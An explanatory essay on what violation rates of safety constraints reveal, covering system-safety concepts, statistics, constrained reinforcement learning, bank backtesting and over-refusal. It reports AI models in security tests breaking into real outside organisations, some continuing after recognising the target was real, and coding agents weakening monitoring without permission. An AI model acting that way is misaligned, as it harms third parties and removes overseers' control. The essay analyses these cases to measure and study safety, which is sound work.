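# What the Frequency of Safety-Constraint Violations Says About Safety

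## What is a safety-constraint violation, and what does its rate measure?

A safety constraint is a condition that a system's behaviour must satisfy to prevent a harm, such as a rule that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) may not enter computer systems outside its assigned task. A violation is any failure to satisfy the constraint, whether or not harm follows. Developers, regulators and users of AI count violations, divide the count by the amount of use, and treat the resulting violation rate as evidence of how safe a system is. Airlines and chemical plants kept such counts long before AI developers.

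It is less obvious how much we can conclude from the number. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs of the company's security tests found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected in total.

Six incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, which sounds reassuring. The tests had also instructed the models to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and had wrongly told them that they had no internet connection. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Fortune (2026) instead reported that the models "broke out" of their test environment, and noted that Anthropic was the second major AI laboratory within a month to disclose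 real-world hacks by its own technology. Both accounts describe the same six runs, and choosing between them requires some terms from safety engineering and some basic probability.

### Hazards, constraints and violations

The vocabulary comes largely from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, and tried to prevent accidents by making parts less likely to fail. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson instead explains losses as failures to enforce a constraint, meaning a condition that would have prevented them. At the Bhopal chemical plant, the constraint was that a toxic compound, MIC, must never touch water. A system can violate a constraint even when every part works as specified, because the parts may interact in unsafe ways.

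A harm, or loss, is damage to something that people value, such as lives, property, the environment, or confidential data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson restricts the word to states that the system never needs to be in. Air traffic requires aircraft to be in the air, so two aircraft in flight are not a hazard, but two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, derives the constraint by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". The handbook also warns against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because it leaves the actual condition unstated. People would disagree about what violates "the model must not behave unsafely", but they could usually agree on what violates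 "the model must not gain access to any system outside the exercise".

Whether a violation ends in harm depends on the surroundings as well as on the system. Leveson describes how the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. Both ships broke the same constraint, but the outcomes differed because of shallow water and the speed of the ship, among other things. Counting only sinkings would have missed the earlier violation. Counting violations is useful in practice because they are more frequent than disasters and so give information sooner.

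The test environment mattered just as much in one of Anthropic's tests. The test's designers had invented a target company whose name happened to match a live internet domain. If they had chosen another name, the same behaviour by the same model might have affected nobody.

### Safety is not reliability

A violation rate resembles a measure of reliability, which Leveson defines as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. Her simplest example of the difference is a pressure tank. A stronger tank is more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

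Suppose that a thin-walled tank bursts once in 100 years and causes 1 million dollars of damage, while a thick-walled tank bursts once in 1,000 years and causes 20 million. The thicker wall makes bursts 90% less frequent but doubles the average damage per year, from 10,000 dollars to 20,000. The burst rate doesn't include severity, so it ranks the two tanks in the wrong order. The textbook chapter *Safety*, which applies the example to machine learning, recommends a thinner wall with a relief valve that lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous. The tank with the valve would be safer, even though a log of its valve openings might well have more entries than a log of bursts.

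An operator who averts an accident by departing from written procedure is, in Leveson's terms, unreliable but safe. Someone who measures safety by counting breaches of procedure would wrongly count that act as unsafe.

Engineers disagree about how much a safety argument should rely on numbers. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's lessons to AI and advises developers to assume the system will fail and show how they will respond, rather than advertise its performance figures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how aircraft engineers write acceptable failure rates into their safety requirements. For some events, the engineers require that none be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type. But Bloomfield and Rushby's history of aircraft accidents also supports Dobbe's caution. They attribute no modern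 aircraft accident to a failure in checking the system against its written safety requirements. Investigators traced the failures to wrong or missing requirements. This matters for violation rates because they can cover only the constraints that somebody thought to write down.

Bloomfield and Rushby also insist that safety is a property of a mechanism together with its environment. A violation rate measured for a model in one setting, with one set of tools and users, applies to that combination rather than to the model alone.

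### Count and exposure

The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for a violation, measured in responses, sessions, hours or miles. A rate can't be interpreted without its unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can change the rate greatly.

Anthropic's figures yield different violation rates depending on what is counted. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, and six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A critic could count only the runs in which the model concluded that its target was real, which were five of the six. In four of these an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued the attack, and in the fifth an internal research model stopped, which gives a rate of 80%. That figure is too high, because a run in which a model recognised a real system and left it alone would not have been listed as an incident.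 But it measures what these models do once they know a target is real, which the one-in-23,500 rate does not.

An organisation can make almost any safety record look good if it chooses how to count its opportunities to fail. Some researchers have called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that one can imagine a failure in every second of a hazardous operation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant with one fatal accident a day would still avoid failure tens of thousands of times a day. Dulac and colleagues recommend comparing accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation.

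A short formula converts a violation rate per response into a rate per session. If each response violates the constraint with probability p, independently of the others, a session of n responses contains at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and n at 100, that probability is about 9.5%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.1% rate per response, and a critic could truthfully cite the 9.5% rate per session. If violations cluster, so that one makes the next more likely, fewer sessions are affected than the formula predicts.

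Volume of use matters as much as the unit. One violation per million queries is 1,000 violations in a billion queries. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used automated judges, which make errors, to read transcripts of AI agents working on software. In 1.9% of the sessions from a public collection, the judges found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, the judges would flag about 19,000 sessions in a million. The rate helps a user decide whether to trust the next session, but a regulator who must plan for the consequences needs the total.

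### Ordinary use, deliberate attack and blocked attempts

Violation rates measured in ordinary use and under attack can describe different things, even when they have the same unit. In ordinary use, the inputs come from people's everyday work, and most are harmless. An attacker searches for inputs that cause a violation and tries again after each failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use the classical terms, in which safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system.

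An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed at least once. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance may be higher, because a real attacker also learns from failures. VentureBeat compared what developers disclosed about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, gave benchmark scores but did not break down attackers' success by the kind of agent under attack or show how success grew with repeated attempts. A reader cannot estimate risk from such a score without knowing how many tries the benchmark allowed.

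Anthropic's six runs fit neither description well. No outsider attacked the models, but their task was to attack, and they ran without the filters and monitoring that the company adds for the public. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

We should also distinguish violations that a system attempts from those it completes. Suppose an agent tries to reach a forbidden server in 1% of sessions and a firewall stops 95% of these attempts. The rate of attempted violations is 1% per session, and the rate of completed violations is 0.05%. A better firewall would lower the second rate even if the agent behaved the same way. We should therefore count attempts to learn how the model tends to behave, and completed violations to learn how much harm the whole system will let through.

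Records tend to over-represent completed violations because they are easier to find than failed attempts. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and added that there were probably more attempts that failed. In Anthropic's tests, the model Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, failed at all of them, and then found a free email service that did not require a phone number. Its malicious software package ran on 15 real systems. A count of completed break-ins includes this run as a single violation.

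### The probability behind a count

A violation count depends partly on chance, so two teams that test the same system in the same way will usually get different counts. A few standard tools describe how much these counts vary. All numbers in the examples below are invented.

The binomial model applies when the exposure consists of separate trials, each of which either contains a violation or doesn't. It assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability p of a violation. Correlated trials carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The probability of exactly k violations in n trials is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, multiplied by pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If a system violates a constraint in 1% of sessions, a test of 200 sessions will have two violations on average, but only 27% of such tests will have exactly two. About one in 20 will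 have five or more, and a team that gets such a result could easily conclude that the rate is 2.5% or higher.

Statisticians use the Poisson model for violations spread over continuous exposure, such as miles or hours. Its only input is the average count, λ, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of exactly k violations is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For example, a fleet of cars with two crashes per million miles will average three crashes in 1.5 million miles. About 8% of stretches that long will have six or more crashes, at least double the average, even though nothing about the cars or the roads has changed.

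Both models calculate the likely counts from a known rate, but in practice the tester has the count and wants the rate. A confidence interval is a range of rates calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. Suppose a test finds 20 violations in 1,000 sessions, an observed rate of 2%. A common approximation adds and subtracts 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of sessions, which gives an interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. Strictly, the 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate.

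Most people want that probability, and a Bayesian credible interval provides it but requires an extra assumption. The analyst first states how plausible each possible rate was before the test (the prior), then updates it with the data. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the same 20 violations give a 95% credible interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. If another analyst bases the prior on an earlier version of the system that had a lower rate, and gives it the weight of 10 violations in 1,000 sessions, the interval runs from about 1.0% to 2.1%. The difference comes entirely from the prior, so an analyst who reports a credible interval should also report the prior.

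A reviewer can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to judge whether a system is acceptable, which an interval alone cannot establish. The odds after an observation equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Suppose a reviewer gives a system a one in five chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4. Unsafe systems of this type violate the constraint in 4% of sessions, and acceptable ones in 0.5%. The reviewer checks one session at random and finds a violation. The likelihood ratio is 4 divided by 0.5, or 8, so the odds become 8 to 4, which is a two-thirds probability that the system is unsafe.

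If acceptable systems broke the rule as often as unacceptable ones, perhaps because the rule was too strict, the ratio would be 1 and a violation would not change the odds. The ratio differs between the two readings of Anthropic's six runs. An acceptable model might also attack a real company if it had been told that everything in reach was simulated, so the break-in alone shifts the odds rather little. But an acceptable model is less likely to carry on after recognising that the company is real. Anthropic reports that in two of those four runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. How much those two runs should count against the model depends on how often an acceptable model would convince itself of the same thing.

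## Does a violation rate reflect the system or the constraint?

A violation rate can change even when the system has not. Suppose a company forbids its coding agent to open files outside the project folder, and it logs 1 violation per 100 sessions. A month later the rate is 2 per 100. The agent may have begun to open more files that it doesn't need. But the company may also have narrowed the permitted folder, so that files the agent had always opened are now off limits. Users may be giving the agent longer tasks, with more occasions to leave the folder. Or a better monitor may be catching violations that the old one missed.

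A rate therefore depends on the system's behaviour, the strictness of the constraint, the opportunities to violate it, and detection. If we ignore false alarms, the average number of recorded violations per session is the number of opportunities per session, times the probability of a violation at each opportunity, times the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real violations that it flags). With 10 opportunities, a probability of 0.2% and a sensitivity of 50%, the monitor records an average of 1 violation per 100 sessions. That rate would double if the opportunities rose to 20, the probability to 0.4%, or the sensitivity to 100%. The probability could rise because of a change in either the agent or the rule. The company can't tell from the rise in the rate alone which of these changes happened.

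A low rate is just as ambiguous. The agent may be careful, the rule may be lax, there may be few opportunities to break it, or the monitor may miss violations. Monitor errors can distort a count in several ways, so the discussion from here on assumes a perfect monitor.

### The limit as a threshold

In a simple model, X measures the system's behaviour, and a violation occurs whenever X exceeds a limit c. The violation rate is the probability P(X > c), so it depends on both the system and the limit. If X follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), it exceeds 2 about 2.3% of the time and 3 about 0.13% of the time. Moving the limit from 2 to 3 therefore cuts the violation rate by a factor of about 17, although the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

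Suppose a self-driving van's speeds at a checkpoint are normally distributed, with a mean of 30 miles per hour and a standard deviation of 2. Under a limit of 34, the van violates the constraint on 2.3% of passes. The operator could reduce this to 0.13% by persuading the authorities to raise the limit to 36. It could get the same reduction under the old limit by slowing the van to an average of 28, or by keeping the average at 30 and cutting the standard deviation to 1.33. The rate here depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the limit, and each of these changes raises that number from two to three.

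The changes are not equally good for pedestrians. Suppose serious injuries become likely above 40 miles per hour. If the limit rises and the van drives as before, it will still exceed 40 about once in 3.5 million passes. Slowing the van reduces this to about once in a billion, and steadier driving reduces it further. We shouldn't take these figures literally, because real speeds rarely follow a bell curve so far from the average, but a new speed limit can't make the van safer if it drives the same way.

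An operator who records every speed, not only the violations, can avoid this particular confusion by recalculating the rate for any limit. The model also requires X to stay the same when c changes. That is often not true of AI systems, because developers may train a system against the limit itself.

### Training an agent to a budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a score called the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which rises when the agent does something unsafe, and a limit on that cost, called the budget, d. The goal is to find the policy π (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected reward J_R(π) while keeping the expected cost J_C(π) at or below d. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the expected cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode (one attempt at the task). An agent with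 a budget of 25 can therefore average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still satisfy the constraint.

The standard method penalises cost using a multiplier, λ, which can't be negative. The agent maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), so a higher λ makes unsafe behaviour less attractive. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes training as alternating between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ. Each adjustment adds a small multiple of J_C(π) − d to λ, or sets λ to zero if the sum is negative. The multiplier therefore rises while J_C(π) is above d and falls while it is below.

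At an exact solution, the multiplier λ and the expected cost J_C(π) satisfy complementary slackness, λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0, so at least one of the two factors must be zero. If the multiplier is positive, the expected cost must equal d, and the constraint is binding. If the expected cost is below d, the multiplier must be zero. The constraint is then slack, and the agent behaves as it would without the constraint.

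Suppose a robot chooses a speed v, its reward is 12v − v², and its expected cost is 5v. Without a constraint, it would choose a speed of 6, with a reward of 36 and a cost of 30. Under a budget of 25, it slows to 5, and its cost is exactly 25. The reward falls to 35 and the multiplier is 0.4, so one more unit of budget would raise the reward by about 0.4. Under a budget of 40, the robot would return to a speed of 6 and leave 10 units of the budget unused.

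Now suppose a clumsier robot has an expected cost of 10v, making it twice as dangerous at any speed. Under a budget of 25 it slows to 2.5, and its cost is also 25. A regulator who compared the two robots by their costs would find no difference. But the robots differ in how much work they get done, since the clumsier one's reward is only 23.75.

Experiments show much the same pattern. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with seven methods that take account of costs and with PPO, a common method that here ignored them. The cost budget was 25 per episode. In a task called Point Goal, where a robot moves between goals in an arena full of hazards, PPO had an average cost of 100.4, while five of the seven cost-aware methods finished between 24.8 and 25.2. Those similar costs mostly reflect the shared budget, so they don't show that the five methods produce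 equally careful robots. In a block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with a cost multiplier, from 25 to 81, but raised its cost only from 24.6 to 24.9.

On two other tasks, PPO stayed within the budget at the easiest level even though it had learned nothing about costs. Its average cost was 15.0 on Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazard zones, and 20.2 on Humanoid Height, where a humanoid robot moves forward under a low ceiling. A cost-aware agent's compliance on these tasks at that level is therefore very weak evidence that its safety training worked.

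The harder levels of the same tasks kept the budget at 25, but PPO's average cost changed:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 | 21.8 | 36.7 |
| Humanoid Height | 20.2 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Point Goal | 100.4 | 97.3 | 192.7 |

In Humanoid Height, the harder levels lower the ceiling from 1.30 to 1.00 metres, which makes the constraint stricter. In Walker Pathway, they reduce the largest gap between hazards from 6 metres to 2, which gives the robot more chances to step in a hazard. PPO's reward on these tasks does not depend on ceilings or hazards, so training gave the robots no reason to become more reckless. They may still have behaved somewhat differently. Those on the harder paths, for example, earned more reward for walking and may have met more hazards partly because they covered more ground.

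Whether a constraint is slack also depends on the agent. Tomilin and colleagues also tested SAC, another method that ignores costs, and it went over budget on the easiest level of Humanoid Height, where PPO had stayed within budget. Training also doesn't always reach the solution that the theory describes. Because the constraint was slack for PPO on that level, PPO-Lagrangian should have earned as much reward as PPO, but it earned about half as much and had a cost of only 6.4. A developer who saw only that cost might credit the constraint with making the robot safe, even though a robot trained with plain PPO would also have stayed within budget and would have done more of the task.

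### What an average cost leaves out

A budget for the average cost lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. If an agent's cost alternates between 0 and 50 from one episode to the next, its average is 25, so it meets a budget of 25 even though half its episodes are at double the budget. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of adding up the violations that occur during training. Cumulative, or soft, violation adds each episode's cost minus the budget, so −25 and +25 cancel out. Hard violation adds only the positive differences, so the same two episodes add 25.

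This kind of alternation can come from the multiplier itself. Belouadah and colleagues explain that the multiplier reacts late. The agent behaves unsafely while the multiplier is still low, then becomes too cautious once it has risen, so the cost swings back and forth around the budget. The average over all of training may look fine.

Yu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by keeping the hard violation at zero throughout training, with high probability, provided that it starts from a policy known to be safe. But they define hard violation using the policy's expected cost in each episode, so a single episode can still go over the budget when the expected cost is below it.

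An average also doesn't show how the cost built up. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. They compare two paths through a danger zone with similar total costs. The agent takes eight unsafe steps in a row on one path and at most three in a row on the other. They therefore propose recording the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. This is a good measure of severity if the harm grows with time spent in the zone, as it might for a robot near a fire, but it would miss a single catastrophic step.

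We could instead count the episodes that go over budget. Safe episodes can no longer cancel unsafe ones, but we lose the size of each excess. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, measured both. They trained neural networks that adapt to a new task by using a record of their earlier episodes, without any change to their weights. One system, Safe AD, received the budget as an input. Another, A-Lag, also had a multiplier, which rose after an episode over budget and fell after one under it. The average excess per episode is

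average excess = share of episodes over budget × average overshoot in those episodes

In a task where a four-legged robot had to respect a hidden speed limit, A-Lag and Safe AD both had an average excess of about 2.2 across all episodes. A-Lag went over budget less often, in 18.4% of episodes compared with 35.6% for Safe AD, but its overshoots averaged about 12, compared with about 6 for Safe AD. The multiplier seems to have contributed to A-Lag's larger overshoots. With the multiplier held at zero, A-Lag went over budget more often, in 21.0% of episodes, but its average excess was only 1.56.

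The comparison went the other way for a simulated robot called HalfCheetah. A-Lag broke the budget more often (in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%) but by less each time (about 13 against 20), and its average excess over all episodes was lower. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of episodes that break the budget and the average excess. The share is the better guide if any excess is enough to ruin the outcome, and the average excess is better if damage grows in proportion to the excess.

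### The safety paradox

The rate of violations during training also affects what the agent can learn. To avoid danger, an agent must estimate where danger begins, and it learns this partly from violations. As it becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so its estimates get worse and it may become less safe again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this a safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR.

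The agents in their analysis estimate danger from N, the number of steps until the first violation. The danger score of a situation is the expected value of γᴺ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a violation 10 steps away gives a score of 0.90, one 100 steps away gives 0.37, and a situation that never leads to a violation scores 0. The agent estimates the score by averaging over K recorded runs from the same situation. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected error, as a fraction of the true score, is at most

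|ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ

where μ is the average of N and σ is its standard deviation. For a safer policy, violations are further away, so μ is larger. Yang and colleagues also prove that σ is at least as large, under certain assumptions.

With 100 runs and γ at 0.99, the formula limits the error to about 2% if the first violation comes after 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If it comes after 100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 50, the limit rises to about 74%. The same number of runs therefore gives much weaker assurance about the agent's estimate in the second case.

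The theorem shows less than the word "paradox" suggests, because it gives only an upper limit on the error, and that limit can rise without the error rising. The result about σ covers only situations that are far from danger but will eventually lead to a violation. The experiments are more direct evidence. Across 14 simulated tasks, Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary version of their algorithm with one that adds a second policy, meant to violate the constraint while staying close to the main policy's behaviour. Violations made up less than 1% of the ordinary version's stored data in nearly all tasks, and its costs kept spiking late in training. Adding the second policy raised the share of violations about tenfold in most tasks. The estimates of danger were more accurate in the four tasks for which they show the errors, and the main policy had the lowest average cost of all the algorithms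 they tested.

The safer system had far more violations in its training data, so an auditor who compared the two systems by violation count would have ranked them in the wrong order. The extra violations came from a policy that nobody intended to deploy, and they happened in a simulator, where they could do no damage. A violation rate from training is hard to interpret unless we know which policy produced the data and whether its designers wanted it to fail.

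### Limits that a bank should sometimes exceed

Some limits are supposed to be violated at a known rate. Banks use one called value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that their trading should exceed on only a small share of days. If a 99% estimate is correct, there is a 1% chance each day of a larger loss, which regulators call an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model produces about 2.5 exceptions a year on average. Comparing the actual count with this expected number is called backtesting.

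In the threshold model, X is the day's loss, and the bank chooses c so that P(X > c) is 1%. The exception rate therefore measures how accurately the bank set its limit, not how much risk it takes. If a bank doubles all its positions and correctly doubles its value-at-risk from $1 million to $2 million, it can expect to lose twice as much on a bad day, but its exception rate is still 1%.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, sorts the yearly count of exceptions into three zones: green for up to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Under the committee's 1996 rules, a bank in the green zone had to hold capital of roughly three times its average value-at-risk. The multiple rose through the yellow zone and reached four in the red.

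The zones allow for chance, but a bank can still land in the wrong one by chance. If days are independent, the binomial distribution gives a bank with a correct model a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions, which would put it in the yellow or red zone. Its chance of reaching red is only about 0.03%, so ten exceptions are strong evidence that something is wrong with the model. But a bank whose true exception rate is 2%, double what it claims, still has a 44% chance of a green result, so four exceptions are poor evidence that the model is right.

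A bank may have no exceptions in a year because it set its value-at-risk too high, which makes the limit loose and ties up capital it doesn't need. A correct model can also produce no exceptions by luck, with a probability of 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, over 250 days.

The likelihood ratio measures how much suspicion a clean year should raise. If losses exceed a loose limit on only 0.5% of days, the probability of a clean year is about 29%, which is 3.5 times as high as under a correct model. A supervisor who had put the chance of a loose limit at 10% would raise it to 28% after a clean year. Even a limit so high that no loss could exceed it would give a ratio of only about 12. A second consecutive clean year would be stronger evidence, since the chance of two under a correct model is less than 1%.

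Exception counts also omit the size of each violation, as did the count of over-budget episodes for the simulated robots. A loss just above the limit counts the same as one ten times larger. The Basel Committee now bases its capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but it still counts exceptions to check banks' models.

A bank can compare its count with the expected 2.5, but few AI developers say what violation rate they would expect if their constraint were working properly. Without that figure, a reader can't know whether 2 violations per 1,000 sessions is a failure or the intended result of a rule set well short of the point where harm begins.

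### Telling the explanations apart

A developer can check a rule's effect against a baseline by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the rule in its instructions, in an isolated test environment. If the violation rate is 5% without the rule and 0.5% with it, the rule is changing what the agent does. If the rate is 0.5% both times, the rule has little effect and doesn't explain the low rate. If the rate is 5% both times, the agent is ignoring the rule or failing to follow it. One baseline may not be enough, since PPO and SAC led to different conclusions about the same ceiling.

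A developer can vary the limit in two ways, and comparing them is useful. Scoring the same logs against several limits shows how the rate depends on the limit when behaviour is fixed. Retraining or re-instructing the system for each limit shows how far the system adapts. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, it adapted to each one. Tightening the budget by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

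If the cost stops following the budget, something else must explain the remaining violations. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) found that two algorithms reached an average cost of about 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but neither reached zero when the budget was zero. Safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones at a budget of zero, because costs are never negative and an average of zero requires every episode to be free of violations. The paper also tested budgets below zero, which no agent can meet. CPO stopped violating the constraint at a budget of −1, but its performance dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero, so its remaining violations reflected how it learned rather than the budget it was given.

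Versions of a system should be compared under the same rule. Suppose a developer reports that violations rose from 1% of sessions in the old version to 2% in the new one, but tightened the rule in between. Rescoring the old version's logs under the new rule gives a rate of 3%, so by the same standard, violations fell by a third. This comparison is slightly biased against the old version, whose instructions didn't include the new rule. It would be better to rerun both versions with the new rule, the same tasks and the same monitor. Using the same tasks keeps opportunities for violations comparable, and using the same monitor prevents a change in detection from looking like a change in behaviour.

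A violation rate is hard to interpret without a measure of task performance, because a system that does nothing violates no constraints. On the hardest level of a *CRAX* task in which a six-legged robot must walk with four feet off the ground, five of the seven cost-aware methods finished with a reward of 0.1 or less. Their costs were below 2, against a budget of 25, apparently because the robots hardly walked. Kwon and colleagues had a similar result in a grid world with a hidden goal. The system that went over budget least often, of the three in their main comparison, had not learned to find the goal.

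The equivalent for a chatbot is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Suppose a chatbot gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a cutoff. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. With the cutoff at 1, the chatbot answers 16% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. If the developer lowers the cutoff to 0, the chatbot answers only 2.3% of harmful requests but refuses half of the harmless ones. Its violation rate has fallen by a factor of seven, although it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

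Suppose the developer had instead improved the chatbot's judgement, so that harmful requests had a mean score of 3, and left the cutoff at 1. The chatbot would again answer 2.3% of harmful requests, but it would still refuse only 16% of harmless ones. Both changes give the same violation rate, so only the refusal rate for harmless requests shows which one the developer made.

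## What does a record without violations prove?

A clean record is a test or a period of operation in which nobody observed a violation. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 520 harmful requests, and it refuses them all. A chatbot that answers one such request in 100 would pass this test 0.5% of the time, and one that answers one in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time. A clean record of this length is therefore good evidence that the violation rate is below one in 100, but poor evidence that it is below one in 1,000.

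The calculations below assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the monitor catches every violation. All three assumptions are often false in real tests, which usually makes a record without violations weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### The highest rate compatible with a clean record

If each trial has probability p of a violation, n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate that makes this probability exactly 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

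upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 clean trials, the bound is 0.57%, or about one violation in 174 trials.

When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

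| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

The rule of three slightly overstates the bound, so it errs toward caution. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Making the bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials without a violation. At 95% confidence, a developer needs 299 such trials for a bound of one in 100, 2,995 for one in 1,000, and 29,956 for one in 10,000.

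### What the bound does not mean

The bound is not an estimate of the violation rate. After 520 clean trials the true rate could be 0.5%, 0.001% or zero.

As with any confidence interval, the probability that the true rate is within the bound depends on what we knew before the test, so it need not be 95%. Suppose that 99 in 100 chatbots of this type answer 1% of harmful requests, and the remaining one answers 0.1%. Most of the worse chatbots will fail the test, but they are so common that they still make up 47% of those that pass. A chatbot that passes therefore has a 47% chance of having a violation rate well above the 95% bound. An analyst who initially treats every rate as equally plausible gets a credible bound almost identical to the one from the rule of three, which may be why people often confuse credible bounds with confidence bounds.

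The bound also assumes that the developer would have reported the test whatever the result. If a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true violation rate of 0.57%, on average one of them will show no violations. Someone who sees only that version's result will be misled, even though every number in the report is correct.

### How far should a clean record move belief?

An upper bound doesn't tell a reviewer how much to change their mind, but the likelihood ratio does. Let p₁ be the violation rate of an unsafe system and p₀ the rate of an acceptable one. For n clean trials, the ratio is

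[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench. If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, passing without a violation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A reviewer who initially put the probability that the system is unsafe at 50% would lower it to 44%. The test hardly helps, because a system with either rate would probably pass it.

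If the rates are ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, the same clean record has a likelihood ratio of 0.073 and lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 7%. At 1%, the unsafe system would have averaged about five violations, so seeing none is informative.

A single violation in the 520 trials has a likelihood ratio of (p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]⁵¹⁹. The first factor is the evidence from the violation itself, and the second is the evidence from the 519 clean trials. The table shows what a reviewer who began at 50% should believe after each result:

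| Unsafe and acceptable rates | Probability unsafe after a clean record | Probability unsafe after one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the first row, even a single violation is evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unsafe system would have averaged 5.2 violations and an acceptable one 2.6. In the last row, a clean record barely changes the odds that the system is unsafe, while one violation nearly doubles them.

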